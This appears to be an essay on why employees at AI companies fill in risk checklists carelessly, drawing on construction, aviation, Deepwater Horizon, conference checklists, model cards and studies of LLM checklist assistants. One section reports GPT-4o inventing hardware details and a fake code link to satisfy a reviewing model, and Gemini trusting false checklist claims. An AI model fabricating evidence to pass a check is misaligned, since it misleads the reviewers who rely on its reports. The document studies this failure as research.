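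The evidence on planning is more convincing, because a card that somebody fills in days ahead cannot reflect what is on the site that morning. These workers filled in cards in advance even though conditions for proper use were unusually good. They had helped to set the rules, knew that the intensive phase would be short, and had a researcher watching them. People elsewhere will probably do the same, though defenders of the cards might call it misuse.

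A company could prevent this by requiring a supervisor's signature before each job. Havinga and colleagues point out that this would turn the card into a work permit, and that companies would need many more supervisors to use permits for every task. An AI company would face the same problem if its central risk team had to approve every checklist before work could continue.

### Invented data on the Deepwater Horizon

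On the building site, workers mostly wrote down generic but plausible hazards. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, used observation cards, on which workers record the safe and unsafe behaviour they see. A 2010 survey of the rig's safety culture reported that some workers had entered invented data.

Transocean had commissioned the survey itself. The inspection company, Lloyd's Register, said in a statement published by Energy Voice that the aim was to understand Transocean's safety culture. According to the law firm Parker Waichman, Lloyd's Register sent two inspectors to the rig in March 2010, and they spent five days interviewing at least 40 workers individually and in groups. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, a New York Times article (Urbina, 2010), reported that many workers were worried about safety and feared reprisals if they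 reported mistakes or other problems. Some also believed that the company prioritized drilling over planned maintenance. The rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people.

A worker who has to hand in a card but fears punishment for reporting a real problem is safest inventing a harmless problem. Managers then receive a record that looks better than an honest one would. The invented cards did not cause the explosion. Even honest cards might not have prevented it, because workers can learn little about the state of a well by observing how colleagues behave on deck.

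Other figures would have supported that impression. *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, from Aubrey Daniels International, quotes Transocean's spokesperson as saying that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident (an injury that keeps somebody off work) or major environmental event. Workers disclosed only in confidential interviews what they would not write on a card.

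### Where AI decisions fall

How far this applies to an AI company depends on the decision. The table compares the settings on three points. The entries for AI are estimates for the case where an engineer fills in the checklist alone.

| Setting | Is the right answer known in advance? | Does somebody else hear the answer? | How soon does an error show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Mostly | Yes, the surgical team | Within minutes to weeks, if at all |
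| Cockpit checklist | Yes | Yes, the other pilot | Within the flight, if at all |
| Take 5 card | Partly | Rarely | During the job, if at all |
| AI: raising a customer's request limit | Partly | Only if a reviewer reads the form | Within days or months, if somebody monitors usage |
| AI: starting a training run | Rarely | Only if a reviewer reads the form | When the company tests the model, or after release |
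| AI: publishing a new method | Rarely | Only if a reviewer reads the form | After months or years, perhaps never |

A flight recorder can show that an answer was wrong when the right answer is known in advance, as it did at Bedford. An AI company's logs could likewise show whether a training run stayed below a set amount of computing power, but they would not show whether somebody could misuse a method.

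A known answer is also easy to recite without checking, as the Delta crew did with the flaps. People can develop a standard reply to questions without a known answer too. In the invented example earlier, 1% of decisions were risky, so an engineer who completes 20 checklists a year would meet a risky decision about once every five years. By then, the engineer may answer "no significant risk" automatically.

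On the second point, an engineer alone with a form is much like a worker with a Take 5 card. On the building site, a supervisor might read a card during an occasional walk-round, when choosing the winner of a monthly prize, or after an accident, but nobody except the worker read most cards. Assessing a project in a group, as Microsoft's guide suggests, is closer to the cockpit. But cockpit crews corrected only 14% of checklist deviations, even with a trained colleague in the next seat, so group assessment may help only modestly. A junior researcher who doubts the project leader's answer is in a similar position to a first officer, and may have less training in how to object.

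AI companies get even less feedback on careless checks than aviation does. Most skipped checks in aviation have no visible result, but a pilot who forgets to set the flaps finds out during take-off. A researcher who wrongly judges a paper harmless might publish for ten years without hearing of any damage. Experience will therefore do less to correct careless answers, and drift into superficial use will be harder to notice.

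AI companies have some advantages over both pilots and building workers. Pilots often run their checklists while busy with other things, whereas a weeks-long training run can usually wait an afternoon while staff complete one. A Take 5 card is the same for every job, which is one reason workers can fill it in before they know what they will find. An AI company can write different questions for publications, training runs and customer requests. It can also require answers that mention details of the project, which would prevent engineers from filling in the checklist well in advance, though not from answering carelessly.

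## How AI researchers answer checklists, and what changes when AI helps

AI companies do not publish the checklists their staff complete, but researchers have studied large collections of similar forms. Scientists who submit a paper to a major AI conference often have to answer a checklist about their methods and sometimes about the risks of their work. Developers who share a model online can describe it in a model card, a short document with standard sections on topics like training and limitations.

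Many of these people work at AI companies, so the forms probably give a fair idea of how they treat paperwork close to a deadline. The forms are weaker evidence of how carefully a company's staff evaluate risk, because conference authors answer after the work is finished, mostly about what their paper contains, and want reviewers to accept it. In one respect, though, they are better evidence than a company's own forms would be, because when a conference publishes them, anybody can compare the answers with the paper.

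### Authors who answer "yes" to everything

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences on natural language processing (software that handles human language) in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to mark whether their paper included each item, such as the number of parameters in each model, but they did not have to include it and could honestly answer "no".

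Authors answered "yes" 62.7% of the time. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to have higher acceptance rates, but papers with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted. The 848 submissions (8.2%) with the same answer for every item, 664 of them all "yes", had an acceptance rate 8.1 percentage points below average. Any papers that really contain everything on the list should do better than average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked "yes" for every item because they had to complete the form to submit.

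The conferences had included an attention check, an item about describing the method clearly that almost every paper should satisfy. It can catch authors who mark "no" throughout, but only one author did that, and it can't catch those who mark "yes" throughout.

There is also some evidence on whether "yes" answers were true. At the 2019 conference of NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions. The figure fell to 27.7% when counting only submissions where at least one reviewer confirmed this. If the reviewers were right, more than a quarter of the claims were false at the time. Some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, and 74.4% of papers did link to code in their final versions. Even if all the unconfirmed claims were false, this gap is smaller than the gap between records and video in the Copenhagen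 operating theatre.

The checklist may still have done some good. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than researchers had found them in 50 papers from 2018. But the researchers checked the older papers by hand, and the later figures come from the authors themselves, so some of the improvement could be exaggeration.

### How authors answer a question about risk

The 2020 and 2021 checklists covered reproducibility. A newer one, which authors completed for the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing, also includes the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The conference published the forms for all accepted papers in its two main categories. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them.

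A reported 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks. This may be partly because the form requires authors who answer "yes" to name the relevant section of the paper and authors who answer "no" to give a reason, but requires nothing from those who answer "not applicable". In the larger category, with 1,809 papers, only 223 authors (12%) answered "no" to the risk question. If the 53% counts both "no" and "not applicable" answers, most of these authors chose "not applicable".

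Jinnath and Zhao think that nobody should dismiss this question. That seems too strict, since a study of verb endings in Old Norse may carry no risk worth a paragraph. But that is much harder to believe of half the papers at a conference where many people study language models. An author who truthfully answers "no" has at least disclosed that the paper does not discuss risks.

The reasons that authors gave for answering "no" were often short or missing. Of 2,074 such answers in the larger category, about 45% came with ten words or fewer, including 213 with none. Word count is a crude measure because a short reason can be a good one, but an empty box gives no reason at all. Authors left the box empty for 17.1% of "no" answers to the risk question, compared with 3.1% for a question about reporting the use of AI assistants. Apparently, they were more willing to explain that they had only used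 Grammarly than to explain why they had not discussed the possible effects of their work.

In 281 of the 1,809 forms (15.5%), authors also contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a more specific one that depended on it. For instance, some said they had not used or created any code, data or models, then said they had documented them. Many of these contradictions are probably slips rather than attempts to mislead, but an author who reread the form would have noticed them.

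Jinnath and Zhao noticed that some authors who claimed to discuss risks pointed to a section that covered only technical weaknesses, but they did not systematically compare "yes" answers with the papers. No large study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist with their papers. The 2026 position paper *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* argues that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented their results could fill it in just as easily.

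### Which parts of a model card stay empty

Model cards are voluntary on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used keywords to identify which standard sections developers had filled in on 32,111 cards from 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

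| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Far more developers describe how they trained a model, which they know and may be proud of, than describe what is wrong with it. Popular models have better cards, perhaps because more people read them, but most of their developers still left out limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent analysis of 100 cards, found a similar imbalance. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and computing needs, about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered how well people can interpret the model's workings.

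An empty section does not prove that a developer ignored the subject, since some may have tested their models and not written about it. Filled-in sections can also be misleading. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 appear to have got it from software that builds models and writes part of the card automatically. Without those 542 cards, the completion rate would be 0.3% instead of 2.0%, so the rate mostly measures how many people used the software. Liang and colleagues welcome these tools, which they say make developers more aware of their carbon emissions. They may be right, and an automatic estimate is more useful than an empty section.

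### A model that questions the answers

Language models can now write or review almost any section of such a form. Writing and reviewing could have opposite effects on how superficially people use the form, and there is more evidence about reviewing.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that authors could try before they submitted to NeurIPS 2024. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the paper and the author's answer and justification. It then wrote comments and either approved the answer or marked it as needing improvement. Authors volunteered, and the conference's reviewers never saw the results. The assistant processed 234 submissions, including repeat submissions of the same paper.

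Of the 65 authors who gave feedback, 46 found the assistant useful, and the same number said they would revise their paper or their checklist, according to a later summary for the Peer Review Congress. Before trying it, 59 of the 65 had expected it to be useful. These were volunteers, and most users did not return the second survey. Goldberg and colleagues found that those who returned it had started with much the same expectations as those who did not, but disappointed users may still have been less likely to reply.

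Thirty-five authors described specific revisions. Fourteen of them planned to write better justifications on the checklist, six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two planned to correct a wrong answer. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were over twice as long as before. The assistant clearly got people to do more work on the form, but it is much less clear whether the papers improved, and there was no comparison group.

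False alarms were a serious problem. The assistant marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers as needing improvement on every submission, and at least 12 on more than half of them. Of the 52 authors who described problems, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 too strict. One author described a thought experiment and got feedback requesting details of the set-up, as if it were a real experiment. Nobody established how many of the warnings were justified, but a central risk team cannot use a warning that appears on every form to decide which forms to read first. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

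Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether invented justifications could satisfy the assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the authors' justifications in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. After three attempts, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o had described hardware that did not appear in the paper and made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, although it had the paper and could have noticed that the hardware was missing. NeurIPS explained in its summary that the assistant was meant to help authors, not to verify their answers for reviewers.

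### When the reviewing model trusts the form

Newer models can make the same mistake. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash ten papers whose checklists falsely claimed that a link to the code existed. In eight cases, the model took its evidence from the false answer instead of the paper. Telling it in capital letters to check for itself did not stop it from consulting the checklist, although it often reached the right verdict. Only removing the checklist made it rely on the paper alone. This is limited evidence, since the test used ten papers and one inexpensive model that could not open links. Still, a company gets only false assurance from a reviewer that repeats an employee's own answer.

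The obvious remedy is to have the model answer the questions before it sees the employee's answers. *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers* (Simeonova, 2026), another bachelor's thesis, tested this on 80 NeurIPS papers with their checklists removed. The same model agreed with human annotators on 85% of answers on average. Agreement was 99% on whether the paper gave the details of its experiments, but only 60% on whether it discussed its effects on society and 40% on licences for existing data and code. Agreement on licences was low partly because the annotators accepted a citation, while the model accepted only an explicit licence.

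The 60% figure matters more here because the question about society is the closest to risk evaluation. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026) used the same 80 papers and found that the model often answered "no" because no section had the heading "Broader Impacts". An author could presumably have changed the model's answer by adding that heading. The human annotators also disagreed more on this question than on most, so part of the problem is that the question has no agreed answer.

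### An audit that ran the code

AI can also check checklist answers by running code. At STAI-X, a 2026 conference, authors completed a checklist for every table and figure, stating which command reproduced the result and what might prevent someone from reproducing it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how AI agents then ran the code for 133 results in 36 papers, with up to 30 minutes for each. A second agent judged whether the authors needed to fix or explain anything, and people approved each request before it went to the authors.

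The code failed to produce fresh output for 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of these cases, the agents decided that no action was needed, for example because the authors had disclosed that the data were private or that the experiment took too long. After human review, the organisers sent authors 20 requests, covering ten papers, about missing code, errors and mismatches between code and paper. A paper with an unresolved request could not appear in the proceedings. The authors responded with corrections, extra material or explanations, and reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, although some results remained only partly verified.

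More than a quarter of the papers had a problem worth raising, even though their authors had just completed a form for the audit. Without the agents, people would have had to run all that code by hand. This is the best public example of a model making a checklist harder to use superficially. It worked because the agents tested the answers against evidence outside the form, and because people reviewed the agents' findings before the authors saw them.

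Dong and colleagues also reran the audit on the ten papers with problems, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent requested action from the authors in 58.1% of assessments with completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that the answers gave the agent useful context. This is plausible, since an agent that hasn't been told that data are private will keep asking for them. But the agent would also make fewer requests if it accepted excuses too readily, as Gemini accepted false links. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to check which of the additional requests made with blank checklists were justified.

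An AI company could run a similar audit on factual answers, but it could audit answers to questions about misuse only where it can test the method on a safe substitute.

### A model that drafts the answers

Software can already write checklist answers. Jinnath and Zhao mention ConfReady, a 2025 tool that helps authors draft their conference checklists, and Meta uses AI to fill in parts of its risk forms in advance.

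AI help seems mostly useful for factual questions. A program that copies the amount of computing power from the company's records will make fewer errors than an engineer who guesses, and nobody learns much about risk by typing in the number. Questions that need judgement are different, because part of their value is the thinking they require. The researcher in the earlier publication example only noticed that her method would work outside mathematics because she had to write something in the last box. If a model had already filled that box with two sensible sentences about small laboratories, she might have read them, agreed and submitted the paper.

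None of the experiments described here measured whether people think less about risk when a model drafts their answers, so this concern is only an inference. The effect would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The thesis on false links documents something similar in a model rather than in people.

A reasonable argument for using AI is that a good model can draw on far more knowledge of chemistry and computer security than most engineers have, so its first draft might have included the danger. In that case, the company would get a better answer even though the researcher thought less about the question. But when the draft leaves out a risk, the researcher is less likely to add it, and every team that uses the same model will miss it too.

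AI drafting also removes some signs of careless use. At EMNLP, readers could tell that an author had made little effort from an empty box, a three-word reason or a contradiction. A language model writes a full, fluent and consistent answer to every question, whether or not anybody reads it. A company that introduces AI drafting should therefore expect its forms to look better at once, but this isn't evidence that staff are evaluating risk more carefully.

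### What an AI reviewer could add to a company's checklist

The invented company from the earlier calculation makes 5,000 decisions a year, 50 of them risky, and staff fill in a checklist for 90%. When employees answered only one checklist in ten carefully, the company caught 2.4 risky decisions. Suppose a model also examines every decision that has a checklist, recognises half of the risky ones that employees did not flag, and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. With the same 90% chance that somebody acts on a flag, the company would catch about 21 risky decisions. That is slightly more than the 19.4 it caught without a model when employees answered 80% of checklists carefully. The central team would receive about 180 referrals, well below the 300 it can handle.

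Both assumptions about the model are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the model flagged something on every form, as the NeurIPS assistant did, the team would receive 4,500 referrals and could review one in 15. If the model read only the employee's answers, it would have nothing to assess when an employee wrote "no significant risk", and it would recognise far fewer than half of the missed risks. To recognise half, it would also need the project's code, plans and test results.

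The company would also lose much of the benefit if the same model drafted the answers and then reviewed them. A model that overlooked a danger while drafting may well overlook it again while reviewing, and an employee who sees that the answers have already been approved has little reason to check them.

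## Why employees skip checklists or answer without thinking

An employee who doesn't want to complete a risk checklist can ignore it or apply it superficially. Koessler and Schuett mention both problems, but superficial use is harder to detect. Suppose 100 projects require a checklist, and only 60 teams think about the questions. If the other 40 teams ignore the form, the central risk team sees 40 gaps and can ask those teams why. If the 40 teams tick "no" for every question, the central risk team sees 100 completed checklists and can't tell which 60 to trust.

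Answering without thinking produces false assurance: managers draw confidence from completed checklists that do not reflect real checks. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe the general problem that safety activities can provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They see this both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work.

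At the invented company from the earlier calculations, 1% of decisions are risky, and careful employees flag 60% of the risky decisions and 5% of the harmless ones. When a careful employee doesn't flag a decision, the chance that it is risky falls to about 0.4%. If the employee ticked "no" without thinking, the chance is still 1%. A manager who assumes that the employee answered carefully will therefore underestimate the risk by more than half.

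A company can stop employees from skipping a checklist, for example with software that blocks a launch until the form is complete. But their reasons for skipping it remain, so many will probably answer superficially instead.

### What AI practitioners wanted and feared

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked on a fairness checklist with people who would have to use one: 48 product managers, data scientists, engineers, designers and other practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness here includes, for instance, whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. This is very different from catastrophic risk, but questions about it also take judgement, and Koessler and Schuett suggest the resulting checklist as one of several models for AI companies.

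The researchers began with 14 interviews, in which they showed people a surgical checklist. Meanwhile, two of them and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist covering six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items per stage. The researchers then held 27 workshops with 38 participants, who suggested changes on sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or difficult for their team. After the first eight workshops, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of how its introduction might go well or badly. Participants discussed these storyboards in the remaining 19 workshops.

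Most participants liked the idea of a fairness checklist. Fairness work at their companies depended on a few enthusiasts and on chance conversations between people who sat near each other, and they hoped a checklist would make it official. They wanted to use it at points when their teams already paused, and they wanted it to come with examples and guidance. They also wanted product managers to be able to adapt it to their products and senior leaders to support it visibly.

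Participants mainly feared that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure, and that teams would then do the minimum. One participant remembered colleagues who wrongly believed that completing a security checklist had made them secure. Another warned that any item based on whether a team had met a certain number of requirements would be easy to game.

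One product manager in a study by Madaio and colleagues wanted a vice president to see a red, yellow or green fairness rating for every product manager each quarter. This would get the vice president's attention, but a manager with a red rating could improve it faster by changing the answers than by changing the product. Another participant said that the way companies reward product managers already encourages them to look as if they have done the right thing. To prompt discussion, Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of their checklist and used verbs like "scrutinize".

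The study did not test whether teams used the finished checklist or built fairer systems with it. It recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they probably cared more about fairness than their colleagues did, and the people most likely to fill in a checklist without thinking may not have taken part. The study is therefore better evidence of why superficial use happens than of how common it is.

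### Workload and questions that do not fit

Employees usually get the same permission to go ahead whether they answer a checklist carefully or carelessly, and careless answers take less time. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways safety activities in construction waste people's time and attention. It draws on three day-long discussions with 29 safety experts and about 200 hours spent with workers on 11 building sites. One participant said that an online hazard form took 45 minutes, partly because many of its steps did not apply to the job. Another completed four forms every morning, which took more than an hour and a half. The researchers chose sites and participants for variety, so these cases may be extreme.

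If a short risk checklist takes an hour, completing 20 a year takes up about 1% of an AI engineer's working time. The timing may matter more than the total, because checklists often come due just before a deadline, along with privacy and security forms. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' study said that when a team runs short of time, it first drops whatever isn't an official process. The team is then likely to skip a voluntary checklist, and may save time on a compulsory one by thinking less about the answers.

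Even a short form feels long if its questions seem irrelevant. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*. Many of the practitioners found published fairness guidelines too abstract, and a machine learning engineer said they were "not always relevant to the task at hand". One product manager had to add examples to the company's own guidelines before the team could understand how each line applied to its product.

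Irrelevant questions also make the relevant ones less effective. Someone who has just answered "not applicable" five times will expect to do so again and may only skim the sixth question. Raheemy and colleagues describe a pre-job form whose dozens of low-value fields drew attention away from the serious risks.

### Not knowing enough to answer

Some superficial answers come from people who are trying to answer well. Participants told Madaio and colleagues that they worried about missing important harms but did not know what to ask. In one of Deng and colleagues' workshops, a subject expert said some co-workers did not know an AI system could harm people by the way it represents them, for example through stereotypes. If a checklist asked these co-workers about such harms, they could answer "no" quickly and in good faith, and their forms would look the same as the forms of colleagues who didn't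 care.

People who cannot judge the substance of a question may look for a number to reach instead. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports an interview with an ethics worker who had shown engineers software for comparing a model's performance across groups. The engineers wanted to know what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, because neither the law nor the company had set an acceptable difference between groups. The question was reasonable, since the engineers needed to know when they were finished, but once a company names a number, a team can reach it and stop thinking about fairness.

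Fewer employees probably have the expertise to judge catastrophic risks. An engineer may need to know some biology to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and will not learn it from the checklist question. Better incentives would not solve this, because without that knowledge even an employee who wanted to answer carefully would have to guess.

### Pay, promotion and launch dates

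Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They call these people "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to win support by persuasion. Few met outright hostility. Product teams generally said they wanted to help but had to launch their products.

Product managers controlled the time and money. The company judged teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions depended on these measures too. An employee who reports a risk may therefore delay the launch and hurt their own results, while preventing harm doesn't count toward anyone's targets. Krieger described similar incentives at Meta. An engineer in Madaio and colleagues' study said, "I get paid to go fast", but also wanted to avoid doing harm and worried about competitors who released something new every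 week.

The burden of proof also favours launching. A doctoral student who had been an intern at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that slowing the product down would cost less money than leaving it alone. He never saw anyone find such concrete evidence while he was there. If employees must provide this kind of proof whenever they answer "yes" to a checklist question about risk, they have a strong reason to answer "no".

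Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse. The intern had three bosses in three months. A team that changes this often may forget why a question is on the form or how the team answered it last time.

Ali and colleagues mostly heard one side, and many of the more than 150 people they contacted refused to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. One director who did not work on ethics told them that his company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer. Of the six who replied, only one had. The sample is tiny, but a central risk team will struggle to get careful answers from employees who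 have never heard of it.

### The social cost of raising a problem

Even employees whose pay is safe may not want to annoy colleagues. One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study felt like "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising concerns. Another had watched senior staff tell a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, advice that is easier to follow for people with established careers. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected that he would have to recommend stopping a product just before launch, with no protection if he did.

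In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied who feels free to criticise in a team. They recruited 12 people from three teams at two companies, and four activists. Each group played a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. In interviews afterwards, all but one of the players compared the game with their real discussions.

One woman had heard that she was too negative at work, and now saved her disagreement for the issues she cared about most. Another described large meetings where colleagues greeted a new technology with so many enthusiastic messages that it was hard to object. Participants also held back in front of managers and senior experts. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken. But people don't always hold back in front of a manager.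 One team played with its own manager, and its members said they could speak freely.

Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns less harmful to an employee's reputation. An engineer who delays a launch because a question on the form requires it is following a procedure, so colleagues have less reason to call them a troublemaker. There is some precedent in how companies handle accessibility. One participant said that teams at their company used to launch products that were hard for disabled people to use, but now definitely delay those launches.

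Widder and colleagues are less optimistic, because a checklist may protect only the concerns it lists. One participant said that her company's internal tools contained fairly narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, and covered effects on society less. Another would not have mentioned her more dystopian worries in an "Ethical Impact Assessment", because they would not have seemed applicable. A checklist could therefore make known risks easier to raise but unusual ones harder. An open question at the end may not help much if employees have learned from the earlier questions what counts as relevant.

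Teams can lose important knowledge this way. During the game, a card that read "Random Crashes" led one man to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, yet he had never mentioned it. Participants said they spoke freely in the game because it was hypothetical, and that people became defensive once the discussion turned to their own projects. A risk checklist always concerns somebody's own project. The study had too few participants to show how common any of this is, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

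### Answers that nobody reads and questions that keep coming back

Employees soon learn whether anybody reads their answers. A participant in Raheemy and colleagues' study received about a dozen near-miss reports every week, too many to read, and thought management only wanted the numbers. Another said staff never looked at a document again after uploading it. An engineer who writes a thoughtful page about misuse and hears nothing back will probably write one line next time.

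Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. One work permit needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. Each signatory could easily assume that someone else had read the permit properly.

Employees also get discouraged when people read their answers and do nothing. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Unlike an auditor, who is at least paid for the report, an employee who flags a risk in vain has lost time and perhaps annoyed a colleague.

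Repetition may dull attention even when somebody reads every form, because people react less to something the more often they meet it, an effect called habituation. For example, some airline pilots give the correct checklist reply without looking at the control. On one building site, a crew heard about the danger of heat in three meetings on the same day for the same task.

There is much less evidence from AI companies. When a designer in Deng and colleagues' study scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and got the answer. This suggests that some staff see risk as a question to settle once, but the example concerns workshops rather than checklists. Quick answers also don't always mean that someone has stopped thinking. An engineer who has considered the same kind of customer request 20 times may already know the answer, but could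 miss a difference in the next request that only a slower reading would reveal.

### Forms kept mainly for outsiders

A company may tolerate careless answers because the checklist is useful to it anyway. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), two sociologists whose theory Ali and colleagues apply to AI ethics, argued that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders, while daily work carries on separately. This separation is called decoupling. For instance, a school principal can introduce a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

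Later researchers distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In one, staff don't follow a rule, as when employees ignore a checklist. In the other, staff follow the rule but it does little to achieve its goal, which is closer to superficial use. According to the work that Ali and colleagues cite, demands for transparency make the first kind embarrassing, so the second becomes more common, especially where results are hard to measure. Results are hard to measure at AI companies, and the auditors that six of them have promised to hire will be able to count completed forms much more easily than prevented catastrophes. With outside scrutiny, fewer employees might skip checklists, but more might fill them in without thinking.

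The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever is easy to audit, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information. A form with 15 ticks is easier to audit than a good conversation between an engineer and a biologist, even if the conversation does more to reduce the risk.

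Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate the activities that organisations carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, and that contributing to prevention is only part of their purpose. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, add that some safety documents help work get past an obstacle, such as a clause in a contract. A compulsory risk checklist is this kind of obstacle for a team that wants to launch, and the team can get past it by completing the form, even with poor answers.

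Useless paperwork also tends to accumulate. In 2018 Rae and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. In Raheemy and colleagues' summary, clutter grows when organisations duplicate activities, apply rules where they don't belong, or specify simple precautions in too much detail. It persists because adding a task is easier than removing one. Accidents often lead to new requirements, but few events prompt anyone to delete old ones. Managers probably also hesitate to delete a question because they may be blamed if something goes wrong later.

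If an AI company adds a question to every employee's checklist after each incident, the checklist will grow long and fit few projects. Employees then have more reason to rush, and their careless answers may contribute to another incident, which leads the company to add another question.

These theories explain how superficial use can persist without anyone being lazy or dishonest, but they don't show how often it happens. A form introduced to satisfy outsiders can still be useful. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a "sensitive use" went to a committee, and they usually approved of the assessments. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists in general. They doubted that a checklist alone would necessarily change anything, but thought it would bring a project to the attention of experts, who could then talk to the team.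 This is a sensible defence, but it depends on the first answers being honest.

### Whether a ticked list still raises awareness

Koessler and Schuett expect checklists to make staff more aware of risk. A defender of checklists might argue that even superficial use helps a little, because an employee who ticks every box has at least seen the word "misuse".

One case in Deng and colleagues' study supports this. A company had repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklists. The data scientist's team then added some fairness questions to a privacy form that every product team already had to complete before launch. Afterwards, more and more people from other teams got in touch, wanting to work on fairness too. The data scientist gave no numbers, and these people may have already cared about fairness and learned from the form whom to contact. That would still be a benefit, and it did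 not require everyone to answer carefully.

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk published by Comcare, Australia's workplace safety authority, explains why such benefits are uncertain. Paperwork improves safety only if it changes what people know or think, and this changes what they do in a way that makes the work safer. An employee who copies last month's answers may not learn or think anything new. On the Australian building site, workers seemed no more attentive when they filled in Take 5 cards than when managers had banned the cards, although the researchers measured attention only roughly. Any effect is probably strongest the first time somebody reads a question.

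The awareness a checklist creates also has to outweigh the false assurance it gives. Suppose everybody at the invented company ticks the boxes without thinking, and the complete records please managers so much that they cancel the 300 random reviews, which used to catch 2.7 risky decisions a year. Staff fill in a form for 45 of the 50 risky decisions, and somebody acts on 90% of the warnings. To make up for the lost reviews, seeing the questions would have to lead employees to notice and report one in 15 of those 45 risks (2.7 ÷ (45 × 0.9)). That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

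If the managers keep the reviews, any extra awareness from the checklists is a gain, although they take staff time. But a company that only wants its employees to think about misuse more often could give them a talk, which would not create thousands of records that look like risk evaluations.

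## Writing a checklist that is hard to answer carelessly

An engineer can answer "Have you considered the risks?" with "yes" in a second, and nobody can show that the answer is false. A company can make careless answers harder to give or easier to spot through the questions it asks, when it asks them, and the rules it sets. Much of the advice on these choices comes from experience and known failures, and only a few small tests support it.

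### When a checklist is worth its cost

Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies consider the "value of information" when choosing between more and less costly risk assessment techniques. Information has value only if it could change a decision. If a company would start a training run no matter how its engineers answered a checklist, the checklist wastes their time and may create false assurance.

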